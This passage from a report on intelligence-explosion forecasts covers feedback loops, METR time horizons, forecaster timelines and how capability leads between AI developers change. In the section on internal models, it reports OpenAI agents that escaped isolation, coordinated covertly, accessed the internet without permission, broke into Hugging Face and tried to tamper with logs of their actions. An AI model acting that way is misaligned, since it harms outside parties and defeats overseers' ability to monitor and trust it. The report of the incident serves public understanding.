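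Ord describes a 1985 version of the chip loop by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In it, AI does all the work of improving chips, and computing speed at first doubles in two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings completed within four years. Real chips wouldn't follow this schedule, because each doubling has needed more researchers and more money than the last, and a new manufacturing process takes a long time to set up. Chan and colleagues note that AI already helps to design chips, but a finished design still has to wait for a factory to make it.

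These loops could still restart progress, because they relieve the shortage of compute. In the formula for research effort, doubling both labour and compute doubles the result whatever σ is. New chips can provide both, since some can run AI researchers and others their experiments. Hardware progress also would not have to wait for full automation, because companies were already buying far more compute every year before AI could do much research.

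Davidson and colleagues model these connections as a network in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. Greater economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if all these effects together outweigh diminishing returns, so a software loop that is too weak to cause explosive growth alone might do so in combination with the others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. Ord's result is a reason for caution about that date, because a singularity requires generation times to approach zero and a chip factory takes years to build.

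*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a wider "industrial explosion", in which new technology makes all of industry grow much faster. The paper models research effort as *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3, where *C* is cognitive labour and *P* is physical labour and equipment. A hundredfold increase in cognitive labour alone raises research effort about 25-fold. Robots that built laboratories and ran experiments would also increase *P*.

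A period that depended on these loops would probably last years longer than one driven by software alone. It would also involve chip makers, equipment suppliers, power companies and builders in several countries, so one AI company would find it harder to control the process or keep it secret.

### Thorstad's case against the hypothesis

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the claim that self-improving AI would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it far surpassed humans. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and finds little in the arguments of its best-known defenders, including Good and Bostrom. Thorstad also expects AI progress to slow because ideas get harder to find, a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part, and chips face physical limits such as heat. Intelligence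 may grow much more slowly than the resources that go into it. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance.

The last point partly depends on the choice of scale. Ord explains that Elo ratings, the standard measure of skill in chess, are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A straight line on a graph of Elo ratings therefore can't rule out an explosion, though it can't support one either, because nobody has found a natural unit of intelligence.

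The strongest answer to Thorstad on diminishing returns is that better AI software directly enlarges the AI workforce. Chan and colleagues agree that fields from drug development to computer hardware have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. But human researchers multiply slowly, and better drugs or crops don't create new ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that the feedback between AI software and the AI workforce could overcome diminishing returns.

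The existing estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, don't settle whether AI progress would keep accelerating, and Thorstad's point about bottlenecks becomes much stronger if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is roughly right. But defenders of the singularity hypothesis can make a weaker claim. A burst of progress that faded after a year could still take AI from roughly human level to well beyond it, even if intelligence never came close to growing without limit. To rule that out, a sceptic would have to show that progress would slow early, and there is hardly any direct evidence on when it would slow.

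## How long forecasters expect the period to last

Nobody can yet observe when progress will slow, so most recent forecasts rely on two kinds of data about what AI already does. METR tracks the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and the leading companies publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Both have risen quickly, but predicting a date for superintelligence from either one requires several more assumptions.

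### The length of tasks AI can do

METR tests agents on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also pays skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks and times them. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish two-hour tasks several times faster than people do.

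According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could handle software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could handle 12-hour tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can handle has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, and every 130.8 days since 2023.

The choice between those two rates matters a lot. Suppose an AI needed a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, to take over a company's coding. Starting from 16 hours, that is seven doublings, or two and a half years at the faster rate and nearly four at the slower one. And nobody knows what horizon is really necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts for the AI Futures Project, cut his own requirement from three years to one after seeing what Opus 4.6 could do. (He uses the stricter horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of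 the time.)

Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure. Understanding AI notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable, and its latest listed update, from May 2026, added a model already at that limit. Forecasting time horizons even a year ahead is difficult. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a median guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but Opus 4.6 had reached half that by February.

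METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them. The professionals whom METR times have little background on each task, so they are slower than someone who knows the project. Agents scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

### What the companies report

Claude's share of the code added to Anthropic's codebase rose from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. By then, a typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

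Research judgement is harder to measure than the amount of code written. Anthropic tried to measure it using 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had chosen a poor next step. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's answer 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The rise over five months is more informative than the 64% itself, which isn't evidence that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly.

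Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the share of research done with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Two data points can't show whether the rise is levelling off, and staff presumably handed over the easiest work first.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked. Until June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. The company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

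The intern still needs a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more compute, so AI doesn't explain the whole increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

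In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. But Anthropic put the overall speed-up of its AI research at less than twofold in an August risk report, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Both could be roughly right, since a researcher who gets through some tasks four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. People are also poor judges of their own speed-up. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey in it was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

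A METR study found that AI sped up programmers' work by only 4% to 20%. This is probably an underestimate, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

### How near a self-sustaining acceleration is

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by about 9%, short of the 15% needed for a self-sustaining acceleration. The index has been climbing about 15 points a year, so a 9% gain per point compounds to a 3.6-fold increase in research productivity over a year, compared with an 8-fold increase at the 15% threshold.

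That is a large gap, though Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. Crossing it also wouldn't guarantee a long acceleration, because the effect could weaken again if compute or data ran short. In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

AI companies could improve these forecasts by publishing more. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how each company divides its research budget among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

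### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project combines measurements like these with a model of AI research and runs many simulations, varying the quantities it is unsure of. It estimates some of those quantities from data and guesses the rest by intuition. The model divides the future into three stages.

The first stage, in which AI takes over coding, ends with the automated coder. The December 2025 version estimated the date of this milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons. It then moved the date later to account for slower growth in compute and staff, and earlier to account for AI's help with research.

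In the second stage, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. How long this takes depends partly on how good the AI's taste already is when coding becomes automated and on how much compute the company has for experiments.

AI does all the research in the third stage. In some simulations, superintelligence follows within months. In others, the acceleration fades and the company needs more compute to continue.

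In the fastest runs, better taste alone is usually enough to make each doubling of research speed take less time than the one before, a condition that resembles *r* above 1. This happens in 38% of simulations that use the values chosen by Eli Lifland, another forecaster in the group. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. AI can still reach superintelligence through more chips and better coding, but it takes longer.

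With Lifland's parameter values, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 43% in under three years. Lifland's own forecast in December 2025 was higher, at 30% for under a year and 60% for under three. He raised the numbers mainly because the AI Futures Project doesn't model AI speeding up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thought companies with abundant AI labour would switch to research that needs less compute. His median for the time between automated coder and superintelligence was about two years, and Kokotajlo's was about a year and a half.

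These odds therefore depend on a good deal of judgement. Kokotajlo considers the model the best available, but he trusts it less for the time after the automated coder than for the time before. Researchers can check the model's earlier stage against trends they already measure, but no company has yet been through the later stage.

### The forecasts change during 2026

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for top-expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier. METR's revised data showed faster growth, newer models had kept up with that growth, and coding agents had become much more useful and popular.

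By late August, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast dates slightly closer again, but it also considered very fast takeoffs less likely than before. Earlier versions of its forecasting model let a new algorithm improve the AI as soon as researchers found it. In practice, the company first has to train an AI with the new algorithm. The group now simulates those training runs, which slows the steps after the automated coder. Ord calls this delay generation time, and the group concedes that it may have missed other delays like it. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in that update, allows for such delays by giving a 25% chance that at least six months must pass between the automated coder and top-expert-level AI.

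With Halstead's values, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He also thought these probabilities were too high, and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

The same update introduced a simpler way to date the automated coder, from how much AI speeds up coding. Call the speed-up *u*. If AI makes no difference, *u* is 1, so the extra speed it provides is *u* − 1. The method assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 once the automated coder arrives. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

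log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months.

Counting from summer 2026, that is spring 2028.

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the full model's median value, adds less than four months. The doubling time matters more. If it is 3.5 months, as the group derives from Anthropic's staff surveys, the wait is 15 months. If today's speed-up is really 1.2, the top of the range METR measured, the wait is 33 months.

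One reader objected that no speed-up proves a company could do without its programmers, because if AI only multiplies human effort, AI with no humans produces nothing. A 20-fold speed-up does mean that AI must be doing nearly everything, since people's remaining part of the work takes no more than 5% of the time the whole job used to take. But the objection has some force, because the calculation simply assumes that AI will take over the last 5% on schedule.

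The group also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. Again it has to guess a threshold, in this case how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Kokotajlo finds it striking that extrapolating speed-up, revenue and METR's horizons gives nearly the same date. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the same few people chose the uncertain values for all three. They admit that their existing views may have unconsciously influenced their choices, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

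### How *AI 2027* has held up

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story of an intelligence explosion. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the story forks towards the end and has a set of numerical forecasts behind it. Lifland's own median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, was 2030, though many readers took the story's dates as the authors' central prediction.

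The group later found mistakes in the model behind its forecast. With Lifland's median values, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and its replacement predicted one in December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. The old model had ignored that new ideas get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated how much early systems would help. Changes in how the model handled experiment compute, slower growth in compute and staff, and revised estimates each added about a year.

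Events have since come closer to the original story than that correction suggested. In April 2026 the group judged that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by the summer at 70% to 90%. To turn a pace into a date, it stretches the time between the scenario's publication and its automated coder. At 75%,

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2027.6,

or mid-2027. At 60% the date is early 2028.

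This method is less reliable the further ahead it is applied. Most of the later acceleration in the scenario comes from AI speeding up AI research, which is one of the measures on which the real world is furthest behind the scenario. If AI keeps helping with research less than the scenario assumes, the gap should widen as the scenario's progress accelerates.

The scenario correctly predicted that early 2026 would be about automated coding, but it was wrong that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and prioritize acquiring compute in mid-2026. Public attention to AI had also grown less than predicted, as measured by the survey the group chose. The group calls this its biggest error.

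### If nobody slows down

All the forecasts in the summer update assume that AI companies go as fast as technically feasible. The dates therefore don't allow for a government halting a project, or for an agreed slowdown like the one in the group's plan, *AI 2040*. Before the update, the group had been unclear about this assumption, and some members had been forecasting different things.

A company can also slow itself down. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it restricted the use of its Astra model, and within a week the compute for Astra-class training experiments had fallen by 59%. Staff moved about 85% of the freed compute to other models. A restriction on one model may therefore delay the next system much less than it first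 appears to.

### Patel, Erdil and older predictions

Until well into 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that AI would match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he shortened his forecast, but it is an unreliable guide to progress in fields where no computer can check the results.

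The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), giving a median date of 2040 for full automation. Yet Erdil also saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, so even a forecaster who expects a long period may still see reason to prepare for a very short one.

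Surveys of experts have generally suggested much slower change. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the 2023 survey with the median of 2047, and its answers shifted a great deal depending on whether the question gave a year and asked for a probability, or the reverse. Most of these experts build AI and have probably spent little time forecasting it, so their answers are better evidence of what the field believed at the time than of how long the transition will take.

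A third tradition starts from the computing power of the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Davidson's 2023 model, which builds on this approach, first gave 2040 too, but with newer figures on compute and algorithms it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson's guess that superintelligence would follow within a year of AI that can do every cognitive task is a separate judgement, and no one can test it until such AI exists.

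The table lists the main forecasts by the date each was made.

| Forecaster and date | Start point | End point | Forecast | Conditions or basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 | Survey medians |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2023 | AI better than people at every task | Median 2047 | Survey; no major disruption to science |
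| Davidson, 2023 | AI able to do all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Under 1 year | Personal best guess |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 | Made before the model included retraining |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Model plus judgement |
| Lifland, April 2026 | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 | Model plus judgement |
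| Halstead, summer 2026 | Summer 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | No deliberate slowing |
| Kokotajlo's inputs, summer 2026 | Summer 2026 | Automated coder | About 21 months | Steady doubling; no deliberate slowing |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target; may slow or stop for safety |
| Patel, November 2026 | November 2026 | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Personal view |
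| Erdil, November 2026 | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert | 20% before 2029 | Through an intelligence explosion |
| Erdil, November 2026 | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Personal view |

None of these forecasts covers exactly the period from December 2026 to superintelligence, so estimating its length requires adding two of them. Kokotajlo's April date for the automated coder, plus his median of a year and a half from then to superintelligence, gives about three years. Lifland's figures give about five and a half. These sums are rough because medians don't strictly add and the estimates for the second part predate the change that slowed takeoff. They are also very uncertain. In December 2025, Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles for the automated coder were mid-2027 and 2085. The two forecasters differ by two years on when the automated coder will arrive, but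 by only about six months on how long superintelligence will take after that.

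## Who has the most capable systems, and how a lead grows or shrinks

If the period lasts only three to six years, today's leading developers will probably still be competing when it ends. As of December 2026, three American companies lead: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. A lead of a few months is small at today's pace, but it would be large if the leader's AI had started to speed up AI research and nobody else's had.

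### The front-runners

Which company leads depends on the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, rebuilt its main index in October 2026. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall and on three of the index's nine tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on two, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on one.

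Users who compare answers side by side see even less difference. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 rating points of one another on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. Anthropic was 22 points ahead of OpenAI, which means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. Anthropic was 79 points ahead of China's DeepSeek, and people would prefer its answer to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

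The Epoch Capabilities Index can be used to roughly estimate a lead in months. In data Epoch AI collected up to late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2. At the index's recent rate of 15 points a year, OpenAI's lead of about three points is roughly two and a half months of progress. The margins of error overlap, so the true gap could be zero.

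### How far behind the others are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight model had trailed the best closed one by an average of four months since January. (A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and customers can only send it requests.) For each day, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of statistical resamplings. If it must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. The average score gap of 8 points also fits the longer figure, because gaining 8 points at 15 points a year takes 6.4 months.

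Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, and every model at the frontier in that time was American. The largest and best open-weight models are nearly all Chinese, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk covered in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. The four-month and seven-month figures therefore mostly describe the same few companies, over different years and with different methods.

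The lag also looks much shorter on some tests than on others. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the best American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it got about 39% of the hardest problems right in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Some OpenAI and Anthropic models got close to 90%.

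Two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3's hacking skills (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The leading American models gained full control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

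Open models fall furthest behind the leading models on tests whose questions are secret. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The likely reason is that developers tune their models to public tests. The Chinese developer Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that the agency had kept private. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private questions and added more tasks for agents, the best open model's deficit grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although Moonshot hadn't yet published its weights. Among models that people could download, the deficit was 26 points.

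The evidence from later releases is still mixed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models lag proprietary ones by about seven months at judging furniture assembly from photographs. In an analysis covered by HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the engineer Sebastian Raschka found that most major open-weight models were two to six months behind at release. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the lag on narrow hacking tasks has shrunk from the six to ten months AISI measured in 2025.

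| Models that trail | Lag behind the leaders | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined |
| Chinese, since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI | Same index |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI | US government tests |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 on hacking | CAISI | US government tests |
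| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months | UK AISI | 70 narrow hacking tasks |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI | Hacking benchmarks combined |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days | HeadTopics | Progress Index from Artificial Analysis |

Shares of the world's compute are much less certain. AI Futures Project thinks 12% is still a reasonable estimate of China's share, but says it doesn't have a good sense of the real number. It had so little data on the largest Chinese company's compute that it didn't try to grade its earlier prediction.

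A company with a small share of compute may still be able to follow the leader closely. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, from the previous August, is 11 times as high, though Epoch labels that estimate speculative. The two models' scores, 148 and 150, differ by less than the margin of error. If the estimates are right, Moonshot roughly matched a model less than six months old with about a tenth of the computation. OpenAI may well have needed the larger amount to reach that level first.

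### Four kinds of control

Having the best AI can mean owning the chips it runs on, holding its weights (the trained parameters), deciding who may use it, or deciding what it learns to do. Different people can do each of these.

Model weights aren't much use without chips. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but the file is about 1.56 terabytes, and the browser maker Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips in its setup for running the model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's finding that most people who have such a model can't run it. The best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points lower on Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points lower. A frontier developer that rents its chips has a milder form of this problem, since the owner can raise the price or decline to renew. Inside a developer, the chief executive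 and the heads of research and infrastructure usually decide how to divide the chips among research, training and customers.

A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can use it. Kimi K3's file would fit on a single consumer hard drive. The company legally owns the weights, but in practice they are controlled by the engineers with credentials to read or move the file and the security staff who grant those credentials.

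Executives, product managers and safety staff decide who gets access, and software filters enforce many of their decisions. In July 2026, Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help while it was under attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face then defended itself with Z.ai's open-weight GLM. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of this control. It can still set licence terms, as Alibaba does to restrict commercial use of its largest open model. But CAISI points out that people who run a model themselves can get round its safeguards.

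Control over training is the hardest for outsiders to observe. Researchers choose the data and the behaviour to reward, and senior staff approve the written rules the model is supposed to follow. Their choices affect every user, including the company's own engineers. As AI takes over more of this work, the people formally in charge may understand less of it. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI, one pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, could "poison" the systems it helps to build.

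In a closed company, the chief executive can usually overrule all these groups, subject to the board and the law. An open-weight model divides the same powers among its developer, the cloud companies that own suitable chips, and thousands of users who each decide what to do with their copy.

### The models outsiders don't see

Most published comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Developers normally use a new model themselves before releasing it, a practice called internal deployment. According to AI Futures Project, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and released it six weeks later, on 7 April. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician appears in Epoch AI's May data as unreleased. Epoch says companies hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its four-month estimate may be too low.

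A company's best-known product can therefore be less capable than its best model. In CAISI's results from July, Mythos Preview scored 57% on the Chrome hacking test, while Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, scored 38%. CAISI ran both with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, a configuration ordinary customers don't get. Government testers can thus know more than the public about a lead, but only for the models companies let them test.

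Release dates can also exaggerate a lead, because a company that is behind uses its models privately before publishing them. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model. The lead that matters for AI research is the difference between the best systems inside each company, and no published index measures it.

Outsiders sometimes learn about internal systems only because something goes wrong, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI had about 1,200 internal agents working on hacking tests. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

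The law requires companies to disclose little that would reveal a lead. Chan and colleagues find that current mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or don't specify what the company must measure. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but these are incomplete and hard to compare. To detect an acceleration, a government would need much the same internal company data that forecasters lack.

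### How a four-month lead could become forty

Suppose a follower is four months behind, and measure progress in months at today's pace. The gap starts at 4. If the leader's pace suddenly rises tenfold, the leader gains 10 months of progress every calendar month while the follower still gains 1, so after *t* months

gap = 4 + 9*t*.

After four months, the follower reaches the point where the leader sped up tenfold. By then the leader has made another 40 months of progress at today's rate, so the gap has grown from 4 months of progress to 40. If the follower's pace now rises tenfold too, the gap stops growing. The follower is still four calendar months behind, but at the new pace those months produce ten times as much progress.

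At 15 points a year, a 40-month lead would be 50 points on the Epoch index, compared with the 32 points between the GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-5.5. Nobody knows whether the index would still measure the same thing at scores that high, but the follower would be competing with systems at least a generation or two beyond its own.

A sudden jump is the extreme case, but a gradual acceleration would also widen the lead. In the example from Chan and colleagues, the pace of progress rises tenfold over the 17 months after full automation, and a follower on the same path would start accelerating long before the end of that period. When the leader completes its ninth doubling of software quality, a follower four months behind is about halfway through its fifth. The leader's software is then about 23 times better, equivalent to about 20 months of progress at the starting pace, or five times the original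 lead.

Unequal compute would widen it further. Ord writes the growth equation so that the stock of chips, *C*, is visible:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

Here δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher, and the other symbols are as before. If λ is 0.7, a rival with the same software but a quarter of the chips improves at 0.25^0.7, or 38%, of the leader's pace. An acceleration that took the leader 31 months would take the rival about 82. The calendar gap would also grow, even if both started on the same day. The equation assumes that each developer makes its own discoveries, whereas today's followers, who do well with little compute, can learn from the leaders.

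Secrecy makes the difference larger. If a company uses a model internally for six weeks before releasing it, it makes six weeks of progress in that time at today's pace. At ten times the pace, it would make what now takes 14 months. Rivals and governments might then be judging the leader by a model it had long since replaced. Ord concludes that self-improving AI would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because it widens the leader's gap over a rival a few months behind.

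The capability gap between a leader and a follower four months behind can also shrink. If new ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, the leader slows down first, and four months amount to less and less progress. If software reaches a limit, the leader stops there and the follower, if it is on the same path, catches up four months later.

### What closes a gap

A rival that stole the leading developer's model weights would catch up with that model at once. *AI 2027* assumed that by now the leading developer could withstand criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic and OpenAI don't meet that standard, because they aren't yet secure against today's AI agents, though the weights themselves may be better protected. The thief would still need enough chips, and the stolen model would soon be out of date. If AI progress were ten times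 as fast as it is today, the model would fall behind in one month by what now takes 10 months, unless the thief could use it to speed up its own AI progress.

Rivals can also copy a model without its weights. They send it many questions, collect the answers and train their own model to give similar ones, which researchers call distillation. Less than a week after Kimi K3's release, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were doing this without permission, and hinted at sanctions and a ban on Chinese models. According to @IT, 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, soon signed a letter against restrictions on open models. Developers that object to distillation usually cite their terms of service, because it isn't clear that copyright protects a model's weights.

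But distillation works only on answers the rival can get. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on hacking. A plausible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, which would leave few good answers to copy. Rivals could not distil a model that its developer kept entirely private.

Published research spreads more slowly but is harder to stop. Most frontier models use ideas that their developers didn't invent, and methods that others had already found probably contributed to Moonshot's apparent saving of 90% of the compute. Distillation could have contributed as much, and the figures can't separate the two. Employees who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. Less knowledge would spread in either way if companies stopped publishing and AI did most of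 the research, because fewer people would understand the work well enough to take it elsewhere.

The strongest pressure to share the best models may be commercial. Chips and staff cost so much that a company needs customers, and customers want the best model. According to Tom's Hardware, closed developers earned 96% of model revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, between May and September 2025. By August 2026, eight of the ten most used models there had open weights. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes the long-term contest between open and closed models as more about economics than ability. Selling access also helps the leader, since a company with many users may be able to train its models directly on their feedback.

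During an acceleration, that pressure could weaken. A company with enough cash or patient investors might prefer to use its chips for research. Selling less would also protect it from distillation.

Open-weight developers may stop releasing their models' weights. RedMonk finds that the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has generally grown, and that the reasons are increasingly commercial. Meta, once the best-known American publisher of open weights, kept its Muse Spark model closed, and Moonshot imposed stricter terms on Kimi K3 than on Kimi K2. China's government supports several open-weight developers, partly through a national fund of about $8 billion, so the supply of open models could depend on whether the government still sees an advantage in giving them away.

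Followers may be gaining for now. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, and that open models are 4.4 months behind. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This extrapolation is fragile. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy. A follower that relies on copying should also find the last part of the gap the hardest to close, because it has nothing left to copy once it draws level.

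### One developer in front, or several

A long period makes it more likely that several developers will have systems close to the most capable. If progress continues at roughly today's pace, or depends on new chip factories, a four-month lead gives about the same advantage in capability as it does now, and followers have time to copy each new model before a much better one appears. Access to chips would still limit how many organisations could run the best systems at scale.

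If AI research accelerates sharply, a few leaders seem more likely than many. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google seem to be no more than two or three months apart, so the second and third could begin accelerating soon after the first. They still wouldn't be equal, because at ten times today's pace, a company one month behind would lack what now takes ten months to achieve. But the leader would have only a month to use its advantage before the next company reached the same level, and it might not know how close the others were.

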